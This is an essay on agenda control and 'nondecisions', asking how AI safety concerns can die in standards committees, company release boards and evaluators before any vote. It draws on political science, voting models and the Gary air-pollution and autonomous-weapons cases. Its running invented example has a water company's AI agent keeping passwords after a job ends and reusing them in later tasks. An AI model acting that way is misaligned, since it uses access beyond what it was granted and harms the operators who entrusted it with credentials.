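# Agenda control in AI safety institutions and the concerns that never reach a decision

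## How a safety concern can fail without ever being rejected

Agenda control is the power to settle which questions or options reach a decision, and in what form. The agenda of any decision-making body contains far fewer questions than people would like it to consider. Political scientists began to argue about this gap around 1960, in a dispute over who ran American cities. The same gap exists in the bodies that now decide which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve a rule, a test or a delay. When such a body votes down a proposal, supporters can read the vote and contest the reasons, but a concern that never comes to a vote leaves much less of a record to examine or challenge.

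Suppose a water company schedules its maintenance with an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using other software). An engineer there notices that the agent keeps the passwords it receives for a job after the job ends, and sometimes uses them in the next one. She thinks a technical standard now being prepared should require suppliers to test for this. The example is invented, but the process her concern would have to go through is ordinary.

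An employee who wants a committee to address a safety concern has to raise it first, and she may not. Her employer's contract with the supplier may forbid it, or she may never have heard of the committee. If she does write, somebody has to receive the letter, and she can't use a comment form that requires a clause number if her complaint is that the clause doesn't exist. The committee's secretary then has to list the point for discussion rather than pass it to a cybersecurity group that finished its work last year. Before the committee can decide, a working group has to draft the point as an option it could adopt. The group may write a mandatory test, or it may write a note advising operators to "consider" access rights, in which case the members will vote on something she did not ask for.

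If the committee votes down the mandatory test, it has rejected the engineer's concern. If the concern stopped before reaching a vote, nobody has rejected it, but the published standard may be exactly the same. Either way, suppliers keep selling the agent as before, which is the default outcome, meaning what happens if no proposal passes. In formal models of voting, a gatekeeper is any person or body that can stop a proposal before the deciding body considers it. The engineer may face several gatekeepers she never learns about.

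Concerns about AI take this route in three main settings. One is standards bodies, which write technical specifications. In Europe, some of these specifications become harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has officially cited a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply. National delegations usually vote on the specifications, and volunteer experts, many of them company employees, draft them. An outsider is someone who has a safety concern but no vote, seat or right of proposal, and the engineer is one in this setting.

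Company review boards internally examine a model before its release. They often work from a safety framework, which is the company's published policy on which dangers it tracks and what it does when a threshold is reached. Users and academic researchers are outsiders to such a board, as are junior staff who cannot put an item on its agenda.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Their agenda is the list of things they test for. Anyone who fears a danger that isn't on the list, and has no say in what goes on it, is an outsider. The evaluators can also be outsiders at the companies they depend on for access to models.

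### The second face of power

The theory of how concerns drop out began as an argument about method. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals passed, who vetoed others' proposals and whose proposals failed. Different people won on different subjects, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, objects that Dahl studied only successful attempts to enter the city's politics, not failed ones. The same count of the standards committee's decisions would not include the engineer as either a winner or a loser.

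Dahl knew that some people have far more control than others over which alternatives get debated. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) quotes a book in which he guessed that the publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than Dahl himself had over the alternatives debated in a national election. Cobb and Elder complain that theorists of democracy acknowledged this inequality and then went back to studying influence over decisions.

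E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, had already named what such studies miss. He argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every political organisation favours airing some conflicts and suppressing others, because "organization is the mobilization of bias". In a standards committee, the bias can lie in the membership rules, the cost of travel to meetings, or a shared sense of what counts as a technical question, even if nobody is prejudiced. Schattschneider thought that probably 90 per cent of Americans could not get into what he called the pressure system, the world of organised groups where political alternatives take shape.

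*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that power has two faces and that political scientists had seen only the first, which is taking part in decisions that affect other people. A person also exercises power by strengthening values and practices that limit public debate to issues harmless to that person.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined the second face of power, nondecision-making, as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, and political institutions and procedures. It occurs when values, rules of the game, power relations or the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They distinguished it from deciding not to act and from deciding not to decide, because the mobilization of bias can be enough to keep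 a question from coming up.

In a small town that two sociologists studied under the name of Springdale, the school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet. They knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled all its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, and they expected those leaders to use their power and influence against them. Nobody ruled on their complaints, and the only decision was their own, to say nothing. Anticipating other people's reactions can also open an agenda. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, drew attention to another episode in the same town, in which a local club gathered enough support for a measure that the village board gave way, fearing a rival slate of candidates.

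In a 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz widened the term "nondecision" to cover any decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger replied that, by this definition, a decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. The book's examples from Baltimore support his objection, since they include conservative appointments to city boards but also liberal majorities on city task forces and a business association's support for racial integration. The term is more useful if it covers only cases where something keeps a concern from reaching a decision, and not cases where a body considers the concern and rejects it.

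The 1970 book did give a good account of where a demand can fail. It can fail before anyone voices it, before it reaches the people who decide, or after the decision, when officials carry it out. For example, the engineer might win her mandatory test and then find that no auditor ever asks a supplier for the results.

Lukes thinks power has a third dimension, beyond prevailing in decisions and controlling the agenda. It is shaping people's perceptions and wants so that they never form a grievance. For example, an engineer who has only used agents that keep their passwords may assume that this is how such software works. The idea is plausible but very hard to apply. Lukes accepts that anyone who alleges this kind of power must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that prevented them. He finds both in Matthew Crenson's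 1971 study of why some American cities ignored their air pollution, but he admits that such grounds can be extraordinarily difficult to provide in other cases.

### Whether anyone can observe a non-event

The main objection to this is that nobody can observe a nondecision, because it is something that did not happen. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, argued that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, and that an outside observer who picks a few of them as significant is likely to prejudice the result.

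Wolfinger made the fullest case against the concept. He argued that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and requires data that are hard or impossible to get, and that the available data support no sensible conclusion about who holds power. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves conceded that questioning the people involved would be of little use, since some would be unaware of what had happened and others would want to hide it. Lukes reports that Wolfinger also saw a problem of inference. If a theory predicts that people in the engineer's position will complain and they do not, either power silenced them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

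Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of a nondecision confuses covert control, in which somebody quietly stops an item, with a general mobilization of bias, which does not by itself determine whom it will hurt. He thought the ordinary study of decisions could do everything the concept required. He accepted that inaction was relevant to power if a researcher could show that it was intentional.

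In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz granted that a nondecision is "not visible to the naked eye", but argued that researchers can study the process behind it because latent issues and the mobilization of bias are discernible. By 1970 they had conceded that there had to be a conflict, open or hidden, and that an observer who found none had to presume that people agreed. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they replied to Debnam that he could not hold both that the study of decisions can catch these acts and that they are non-events nobody can observe. They also restated their larger claim that, in a reasonably stable polity, the people who shape the underlying norms, precedents and procedures exercise most of the power, rather than those who make decisions or set agendas.

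Their reply works well for a concern that somebody has put into words, because researchers can check for a letter, a log entry, a ruling on scope, or a clause dropped from an early draft. They are then studying one demand that a real person made, rather than Polsby's infinity of non-events, and Polsby himself allowed that goals people explicitly pursue can be studied. The reply is much weaker for a concern that nobody voiced. It is weakest for the larger claim about norms and procedures, because an observer who finds the norms suspicious will find nondecisions wherever he looks. Debnam's distinction is worth keeping for the same reason. A meeting calendar that happens to shut the engineer out differs from a chairman who does so on purpose, and the evidence for each would be different.

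### Rival explanations for a missing concern

Even when a nondecision is well documented, its cause can remain unclear. Suppose the engineer's letter arrived and the secretary never listed it. A supplier's employee may have chaired the group and called the point out of scope. That would be interested exclusion, in which someone keeps out a concern that would hurt their interests. Outsiders suspect this first. A motive alone does not prove it, because in a technical field nearly everyone competent to draft a standard has some stake in the result. Better evidence would be that the same group found time for equally important points that did not threaten the supplier's interests. A travel requirement can also exclude the engineer without anyone having designed it to. It begins to look like interested exclusion when the people who benefit from it defend it against a proposal to change it.

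The letter may equally have been one of 900 comments before a group with four meetings left. In this explanation, attention shortage, the institution had no time or staff to consider the concern. Schattschneider's book already dealt with competition for space on a crowded agenda, according to a later overview, *E. E. Schattschneider*, and two later bodies of work made scarce attention their main subject. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), found from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington that a subject tends to rise when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment come together. These three develop largely independently, so a good proposal can wait for years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), started from the fact that political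 leaders can attend to only so many matters at once. Policy in a given field therefore changes little for long periods and then a great deal in a short one, after attention has shifted.

On either account, the engineer's concern could be sound and threaten nobody in the room, and still go nowhere until there is an accident at some waterworks. But if a company decides how many people staff its own review board, the board may be too busy to hear a concern because somebody preferred to keep it short of staff.

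Or perhaps an expert read the letter, saw that the water company had set up its agent wrongly, and put the letter aside. This is sound screening, because the concern was weak and the agenda loses nothing without it. Any working institution screens out many concerns this way, since a committee that considered every letter in full would never finish a standard. The error to look for is the false rejection, which screens out a concern that later proves sound. It is seldom visible at the time, because somebody has to follow the discarded concern for years to find it, and by then few people remember the letter.

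### A test for nondecisions

The dispute over non-events suggests four conditions that a claim of nondecision should meet. Meeting them makes clear what needs explaining but does not settle which explanation is right.

1. Somebody voiced the concern, in a letter, memo, comment or paper that others can read. This leaves out Lukes's third dimension and the silent administrators of Springdale as well. The loss is real, since the most thorough exclusion produces no letter. Without one, though, the researcher has to supply the grievance himself, and Polsby's complaint applies in full.

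2. An identifiable step stopped it, such as a ruling on scope, a closed consultation or a redraft. "The culture of the committee" is too vague to count, though it may explain why a particular person took the step.

3. Someone had the power to admit it at that step. If the committee's mandate put the matter out of its reach, the place to look is wherever somebody wrote the mandate. Lukes adds a limit concerning knowledge. A drug company that sells a dangerous product in ignorance still exercises power over its customers if it could have found out the danger. Cigarette makers, before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful, did not. A review board that overlooked a danger nobody could then have known about belongs with the early cigarette makers.

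4. A comparable concern got through elsewhere, in another committee or company, or in the same body in another year. Wolfinger himself mentions, in a footnote, a suggestion that comparison might identify non-events, and it is the best answer to his problem of inference: if people like the engineer did get a hearing where the gatekeeper was different, the theory that predicted her complaint is probably not what failed. Comparison also makes sound screening harder to believe, though the other committee may simply have been credulous. With so few bodies at work on AI safety, a close match will often be hard to find.

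## Formal models of who controls what is voted on

In a formal model, a researcher can change one rule while keeping everyone's preferences the same, which is almost never possible in a real committee. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have used such models to work out how much a person gains by controlling what others vote on. They had legislatures and local referendums in mind, but the reasoning also applies to a standards committee deciding how strictly suppliers should test an AI agent.

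### Making the only proposal

The possible tests lie on a scale of strictness from 0, no test, to 10, an outside audit before every sale. Each committee member has an ideal point, the strictness she likes best, and likes other options less the farther they are from it. If any member may propose any number, and the committee keeps voting until no proposal can beat the last winner, the final winner is the ideal point of the median member, who has as many colleagues wanting less strictness as wanting more.

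*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote without competing proposals. One person, the setter, makes a single proposal, which the others can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a default outcome that the law has fixed in advance. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who puts a budget to the local voters and wants to spend as much as possible.

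The median member's ideal point is m, and the default, q, is lower than m. She is indifferent between q and 2m − q, which is as far above her ideal as q is below it. She accepts any proposal between those two points (by convention, ties go to the proposal). Everyone who wants a stricter test than she does will accept it too, and together with her they form a majority.

Now let m be 5, and let the setter want 9. If the default is 2, the median member accepts anything up to 8, so the setter proposes 8 and gets it. If the default is 4, the most he can get is 6. If the default is 5, no stricter test can pass. The same members with the same wishes adopt a severe test or a mild one depending on what happens if they adopt none, and the worse the default, the more the setter gains. The median member gains nothing, because 8 is as far from her ideal as 2 is.

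The formula 2m − q assumes that she dislikes a test that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal proved the general relationship without that assumption. They illustrated it with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a sum that all of them think is too large.

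They also concluded, oddly, that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then does not leave them without the service. For the same reason, they doubted zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made agencies justify their programmes from nothing every few years. An agency whose work Congress could not do without might gain from the threat of losing its whole budget.

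### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon offered a good test of the model because the default differed between school districts for reasons that no current superintendent controlled. The default was the amount a district could raise without a vote. It depended on a base from 1916, which grew by 6 per cent a year, and in many districts it was zero or very low. Each year, voters had to approve anything above it.

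Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a default of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it. The threat of closure was real, since some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months.

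The superintendents knew less about voters' preferences than the simple model assumes. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. In the other 42, the superintendents seldom conceded much: 16 put the same proposal to the voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut it by more than 2 per cent. All 42 eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that setters learned from defeat, but found hints that some voters switched to "yes" as closure came nearer. Voters also behaved as if state aid to their schools did not exist, so they thought the default was worse than it was. A setter can profit from that mistake because his threat depends on what voters expect to happen if they refuse.

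Districts with low defaults may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure. A change in the law allowed a better comparison. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, in dollars, if voters turned a budget down. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter*, and found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a worse alternative. This is the best evidence that the default has an effect of its own, because the state changed the default but let setters keep the right to make the proposal.

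Two of the model's inventors took part in all these tests, but other researchers found the same pattern. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon's votes from 1981 to 1986 and concluded that large districts used low defaults and implied threats of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to give. Size seems to matter in New York too. According to *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), which covered 544 districts there, large districts acted more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

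### Keeping the gate shut

A gatekeeper, unlike a setter, may prefer that nothing passes. The political scientists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed gatekeeping power in 1983. Suppose that a working group's chairman decides whether the committee will discuss a test at all. On the earlier scale of strictness, his ideal point is 3, the default is 2, and the committee's deciding member wants 6. If he opens the subject, the committee may amend the proposal freely.

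The chairman can foresee that if he opens the gate, the committee will amend any proposal he sends to 6, which is three points from his ideal. The default of 2 is only one point away, so he keeps the gate shut and policy stays at 2. Both sides would have preferred 3, but he can't trust the committee to pass a proposal of 3 unamended.

If the chairman has a veto after the vote instead of a gate, he can return policy to 2. He will therefore accept anything between 2 and 4, by the same arithmetic that determined what the median member would accept from a setter. The committee knows this and adopts 4. The deciding member is now two points from her ideal instead of four, and the chairman is as well off as before because he is still one point from his. The table adds two other rules for comparison.

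| The chairman's right | Result | His distance from 3 | Deciding member's distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, with free amendment | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gate, with no amendment allowed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Veto after the vote | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, established the general result that a gatekeeping right is Pareto-inferior to a veto held by the same person, meaning that replacing it with the veto can make someone better off and no one worse off. They also surveyed government institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights were rare or nonexistent, although political scientists routinely build them into their models. This left unexplained when and why a body that writes its own rules would adopt a gatekeeping right.

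The United States House of Representatives is the usual example of a legislature with strong gatekeepers, but even there a majority of members can force a bill to the floor by signing a discharge petition. Jackman considered this route for immigration reform in *Letting Majorities Rule*. Committees also have power at the end of the process, when a conference settles the differences between the two chambers' versions of a bill. That power works more like a veto than like gatekeeping, and *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traced much of the committees' strength to it.

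*Stalemate in the States* compared American state legislatures and found that rules allowing gatekeeping slowed policy change more than political polarisation alone would predict.

The power to block business can also develop from a rule written for another purpose, so a search for written blocking rights alone can miss it. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) describes how this happened in the House. An early rule said that when two or more members rose at once, the Speaker would name the one to speak first. By 1881 the Speaker allowed no appeal against his choice. In 1900 another Speaker told a member that he would not give anyone the floor without knowing what that person meant to bring up.

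The veto result also leaves out the time that discussion takes. A veto comes after the committee has spent time on a proposal, and a gate saves that time. Woodrow Wilson, whom Gilligan and Krehbiel quote, wrote in 1907 that the House no longer debated because "It has not the time." A gate also lets a chairman block an item by leaving it off a list, instead of openly refusing what his colleagues have just adopted. If he would rather not be seen blocking a safety test, he may want the gate even though it gets him no better policy.

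### What a gatekeeper may know

The best argument for giving a small group this much control is that the group may know more than the body it serves. Gilligan and Krehbiel asked why a House majority, which could choose its own rules, so often gave up its right to amend committee proposals.

In their model, a policy's outcome is the policy plus a quantity that nobody knows at first, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The committee can spend resources to learn that quantity. The parent body sees whether the committee has studied the matter, but not what it found. The parent body wants an outcome of 0, and the committee wants a higher one.

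If the parent body can amend freely, it will use whatever the committee reveals to move the outcome to 0. This gives the committee a reason to slant its report and the parent body a reason to discount it. When the committee's ideal outcome is 0.1, it can credibly convey only which of two broad ranges the unknown quantity lies in. When its ideal is 0.25 or more, it can credibly convey nothing, so it has no reason to study the matter, and the parent body decides without knowing the quantity.

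A ban on amendments lets the committee keep some of the benefit of its expertise, which gives it a reason to study the issue. In return, the parent body accepts outcomes closer to what the committee wants. Gilligan and Krehbiel showed that the parent body still gains from the ban as long as the two do not want very different things and expertise is not too hard to acquire. If their preferences are very far apart, the parent body should keep its right to amend, however easy or hard expertise is to acquire.

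This reasoning defends limits on amendment. Defending a chairman who never lists an item requires a further argument, though part of the reasoning applies to him too. If the committee can take any item away from its specialists without difficulty, they have less influence to gain by studying it and sharing what they learn. It may be sensible to make overruling them somewhat difficult, though never impossible, and to overrule them mostly when their wishes are so far from the committee's that it learns nothing from their advice.

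Suppose three security specialists sort the letters that reach the standards committee, including the one from the water-company engineer whose AI agent keeps its passwords. The informational argument supports letting them set her letter aside if they want roughly what the committee wants and have examined her claim. It gives much less support to three employees of suppliers, or to specialists who had four minutes for each letter. In the model, the parent body can see whether anyone did the work, but a real committee would need a record of the time spent and the reasons given.

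### When a concern is worth reviewing

Even honest specialists need some idea of how much to screen out. As an illustration, suppose they review a concern whenever

chance it is valid × chance that review averts the harm × loss > cost of review.

If the engineer's concern has a 10 per cent chance of being valid, and reviewing a valid concern has a 30 per cent chance of averting a €2 million loss, the review is worth €60,000 on average. A review that takes five days at €1,000 a day costs €5,000, so the committee should do it. It should do so even if the concern has only a 1 per cent chance of being valid, because the review is then still worth €6,000. On average, 99 out of 100 such concerns would be mistaken, so a committee that finds most of the concerns it reviews groundless may be screening correctly.

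The answer also depends on whose loss the gatekeeper counts. Suppose he works for a supplier that would bear a twentieth of the loss, and the water company's customers would bear the rest. If he counts only his employer's share, the review is worth €3,000. He will then put the letter aside if his employer has to pay the €5,000 for the review. This is interested exclusion, even though he estimated every probability honestly.

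A committee with little time may have to turn away concerns that satisfy the rule. Suppose four such concerns are waiting and the specialists have ten days.

| Concern | Chance valid | Chance review averts harm | Loss | Expected benefit | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps passwords | 10% | 30% | €2 million | €60,000 | 5 |
| Misleading manual | 90% | 50% | €40,000 | €18,000 | 1 |
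| Missed alarms | 50% | 40% | €200,000 | €40,000 | 4 |
| Agents cut off a region's water | 0.1% | 5% | €1 billion | €50,000 | 10 |

At €1,000 a day, all four are worth reviewing. Reviewing the first three takes ten days in total and brings an expected benefit of €118,000. Reviewing the catastrophe would take the same ten days and bring €50,000, so the specialists leave it out. The only reason they don't review it as well is a shortage of attention.

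### How low the bar should be for a catastrophe

The philosopher Huw Price would worry about that result. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. His comparisons include emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when managers overruled their engineers.

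The screening rule supports his principle. If a review costs €5,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of averting the harm, it is worth doing for a potential loss of €2 million when the concern has roughly one chance in 120 of being valid. For a potential loss of €1 billion, one chance in 60,000 is enough. Price also warned that people with interests at stake will attack the messenger's character and motives, which gives a committee another reason not to rely on its first impression.

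The obvious objection is that anyone could then get a hearing by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every ordinary consideration. Price accepted that the worry was reasonable, but replied that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny.

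Price's reply is a good answer to *Nature*, because several of the field's leading scientists share the concern and the journal had no comparable expertise on the other side. It is less useful to a committee, because expertise is a quick filter but favours people who already have a reputation, and the engineer knows water systems rather than AI. Price also said that the bar for setting aside concerns about existential risk is exceedingly high. That is right if setting a concern aside means declaring it groundless. But a committee with ten days may believe the catastrophe is possible and still do more good by spending the time on passwords and alarms. Price acknowledged that limited time and money force choices.

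A short first look removes much of the conflict. Suppose that the first of the ten days on the catastrophe would show whether the claim has a 1 per cent chance of being valid or none, and that the more worrying answer has a one in ten chance. If the answer is worrying, the specialists finish the review, which is now worth €500,000. If not, they spend the remaining nine days on the passwords and the alarms, worth €100,000 together. On average this plan brings €140,000, against €118,000 for ignoring the catastrophe. They may have to give up the misleading manual.

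The standard for a first look can therefore be much lower than for a full review. But if twenty people each raised a different catastrophe, looking into them all would take twice the ten days available. The specialists could limit the number of cases by asking for evidence that a stranger can check in an hour, such as a log in which the agent reuses an old password. That would be fairer to outsiders than asking for credentials, though it would still exclude dangers that have not yet left any trace.

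### A release review with two defaults

Company reviews differ in practice, but suppose a board has to decide what conditions a new AI model must meet before release. The options run from 0, immediate release with no conditions, to 10, no release. The board's median member wants 5, and the head of product, who draws up the agenda, wants 1.

If the default is release, she does best by leaving the model off the agenda. A discussion with free amendment would end at 5, four points from what she wants, while no discussion leads to 0, only one point away. The company then releases the model without conditions and without a board vote.

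Now suppose the default is a long hold, at 8. She needs the board's approval, so she has to bring the matter to a meeting. If members can amend her proposal, they will settle on 5. If they can only accept or reject it, she can propose 2, because 2 is no farther from 5 than 8 is. A short hold, at 6, would limit her to 4. The closer the default is to what the board wants, the less she can move the outcome away from it, which is also how Oregon's safety net protected the voters. But if the person drawing up the agenda wanted 9, the long hold would let him keep the model back indefinitely by listing nothing, even though most of the board would release it on conditions.

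An outsider who saw the model released without conditions could not tell whether the cause was interested exclusion, attention shortage or sound screening, because the result would be 0 in all three cases. Nobody can observe the head of product's ideal point directly, and it is easy to pick one afterwards that fits the result. The researchers in Oregon had a default fixed by law and proposals in dollars, and few safety reviews have these. The voting models also start with a scale that everyone already understands. The engineer had no such scale, because nobody had yet thought of kept passwords as something to be strict or lax about, and we cannot use a voting model to find out how many other concerns are still at that stage.

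## Case studies of public issues that stayed off the agenda

Outside formal models, researchers have to find real cases where similar concerns fared differently. The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two American steel cities that had equally dirty air but acted on it thirteen years apart. Charli Carpenter, who studies international campaigns, examined causes that activists had proposed to leading humanitarian organisations without success. One was a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which work without a human operator. Some of the organisations that had rejected the ban took it up a few years later.

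### Dirty air in two steel cities

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson asked why so many American cities had failed to make air pollution a political issue. He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana. In Lukes's account of the study, the two were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed an ordinance to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

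East Chicago had several large industrial employers, while Gary depended on one. U.S. Steel began building Gary as a company town in 1906, and its mill there was still the country's largest integrated steel complex in the 1970s, according to *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974), a study of water pollution in Gary.

Crenson thought that U.S. Steel's reputation explained most of Gary's delay in regulating air pollution. For years nobody in local politics raised the subject because they expected the company to object, so it did not have to threaten anyone. When some residents did begin to campaign, its executives agreed that dirty air was terrible but did nothing for or against an ordinance. One campaigner later thought that an open fight would have got them further. Gary passed an ordinance largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in. Even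 then, the ordinance reflected what U.S. Steel was likely to accept, although the company had hardly taken part. Crenson concluded that a company can have power over a city's politics without acting in them.

Two cities can differ in many ways besides their employers, so Crenson also used interviews with local leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to be an issue where leaders thought industry was powerful, and where industry kept quiet about it. A strong party organisation usually made the issue less likely too. Clean air benefits everyone a little, so a party can't offer it to supporters as a favour, and the few firms that bear the cost will resist. But where industry was thought to be powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to come up, because the party wanted influence over industry.

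Crenson also found that issues affect one another. A city that took up one benefit of this general kind was more likely to take up others, and activists promoting a different kind of issue could unintentionally push pollution off the agenda. This was part of his reply to Dahl, who had found different people winning on different subjects in New Haven. Crenson argued that a city whose decisions are pluralistic can still be united in what it leaves undecided.

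### Other readings of Gary

The people of Gary may have preferred dirty air to the risk of losing their jobs. Lukes admires the study because he thinks we can safely assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that pollution control need not mean unemployment. But Greer found that Gary's officials feared U.S. Steel might leave if they pressed it about water pollution. He thought they had some reason to, because the cost of pollution equipment often influenced companies' decisions to close older mills. If residents had weighed this risk and accepted the smoke, nobody had silenced them. But East Chicago's workers also depended on steel, and their city acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary's politicians never gave voters the choice.

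A different objection is that U.S. Steel may have been lucky. The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that some groups are "systematically lucky": they get what they want without acting because of the way society is organised. He warns against assuming that if some people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them, since groups often fail to organise even when nobody opposes them. On this view, each resident of Gary had too little to gain from clean air to campaign for it, and the company benefited. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) answer that businesses constrain politicians just by operating normally, and that chance is not a plausible explanation when outcomes keep matching one group's interests.

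Dowding offers a way to tell luck from power. A group that is only lucky will be unable to respond when somebody challenges its interests. U.S. Steel faced such a challenge in the water dispute Greer describes. Federal and state authorities gave the company until the end of 1968 to act on its discharges, and it obtained two one-year extensions and then demanded more. When Indiana's pollution board ordered it to stop in 1970, the company appealed in court and won, partly because the board had not kept a transcript of its hearing. By then, at least, the company had more than luck. But at almost the same time, the same court upheld a much stronger order from Gary's own air pollution board, so the city may have been better able to resist the company than its politicians had long supposed.

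Companies in the area may also have acted more often than the record suggests. *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, the acting chief of air pollution control in a nearby part of Indiana, who complained in 1969 that a company could sometimes keep the rules from being enforced just by phoning a councilman and mentioning moving its operation. A researcher who arrives years later may find no trace of such a call and conclude that the company relied on its reputation, when it had in fact applied ordinary pressure.

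Greer's inquiry into City Hall shows how hard it is to separate the causes of inaction. Water pollution had never been an issue in Gary's politics until Richard Hatcher promised an ordinance in his 1967 campaign for mayor. He won, but no action followed. Greer gave five reasons. Hatcher did not control the city's health board or have a majority on the council. His senior aides gave the matter very low priority. Local environmentalists were busy with air pollution. Officials knew little about the state of the river, and they were tacitly afraid of a quarrel with U.S. Steel. Besides, the currents in Lake Michigan carried the mill's waste towards Chicago's water supply rather than Gary's. The same few officials both feared the company and had little attention to spare.

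The survey of 51 cities does not settle the matter either. Leaders may have called industry powerful because they had watched complaints about smoke go nowhere, in which case industry's reputation was partly a result of the inaction it is supposed to explain. Cities also inherit different agencies and habits of government. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, looks to such legacies to explain why New Jersey built much stronger controls than Ohio after the Second World War, although both states were heavily industrial and worried about their economies. Similar differences could explain the contrast between Gary and East Chicago.

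Of the three explanations for a missing concern, Crenson's comparison counts most clearly against sound screening, because the city next door had judged the same air bad enough for a law. The comparison gives some support to interested exclusion, since the delay was longer where one company had more to lose and could frighten more people. It cannot rule out attention shortage, and Crenson's finding that one issue can drive out another suggests that attention mattered.

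### Causes that sympathetic organisations declined

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, began by noting that campaigners had won bans on several weapons since the early 1990s, while at least as many comparable weapons had escaped their attention. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which treaties restrict, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had committed opponents but no serious support from the leading organisations. These gatekeepers mostly shared the aims of the people they turned away and had no financial stake in the outcome, unlike U.S. Steel, which would have had to pay for cleaner air.

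For her book *'Lost' Causes* (2014) she followed three campaigns from 2007 onwards. One sought amends for civilians harmed in lawful military operations, another opposed the circumcision of infant boys, and the third opposed autonomous weapons. In each campaign, identifiable people were trying to persuade well-known organisations to adopt its cause, so she could ask the organisations why they had declined instead of guessing afterwards.

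In a preview of the book on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that a cause becomes prominent when a major organisation with access to governments adopts it, and rarely when an activist first raises it, however tireless the activist. She called the power of these organisations "agenda-vetting" and attributed it to their position in a network rather than to their own qualities. Other groups watch the best-connected organisations to learn which causes are respectable.

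These organisations have limited money and staff, and Carpenter accepts that they consider a cause's merits, their own mandates and the political climate. But they also consider how a cause would affect their relations with other groups and whether it fits the issues they already work on. For example, health workers, families and children's rights advocates had long campaigned against infant circumcision, but the main human rights organisations gave the issue little attention.

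### Autonomous weapons before and after 2012

Academics began to call for limits on autonomous weapons in 2004, and for more than seven years leading campaigners virtually ignored them. When Carpenter asked people in the main disarmament organisations about the subject in 2009, many seemed bemused. They said civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats and that nobody had yet built or used these weapons. One told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had the subject formally on its agenda.

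Late that year, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged the ethical problems of autonomous weapons in a speech on new technologies. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that nine well-known organisations joined the steering committee of a new campaign within a month. Thirty groups attended a conference in London before the campaign's public launch in April 2013.

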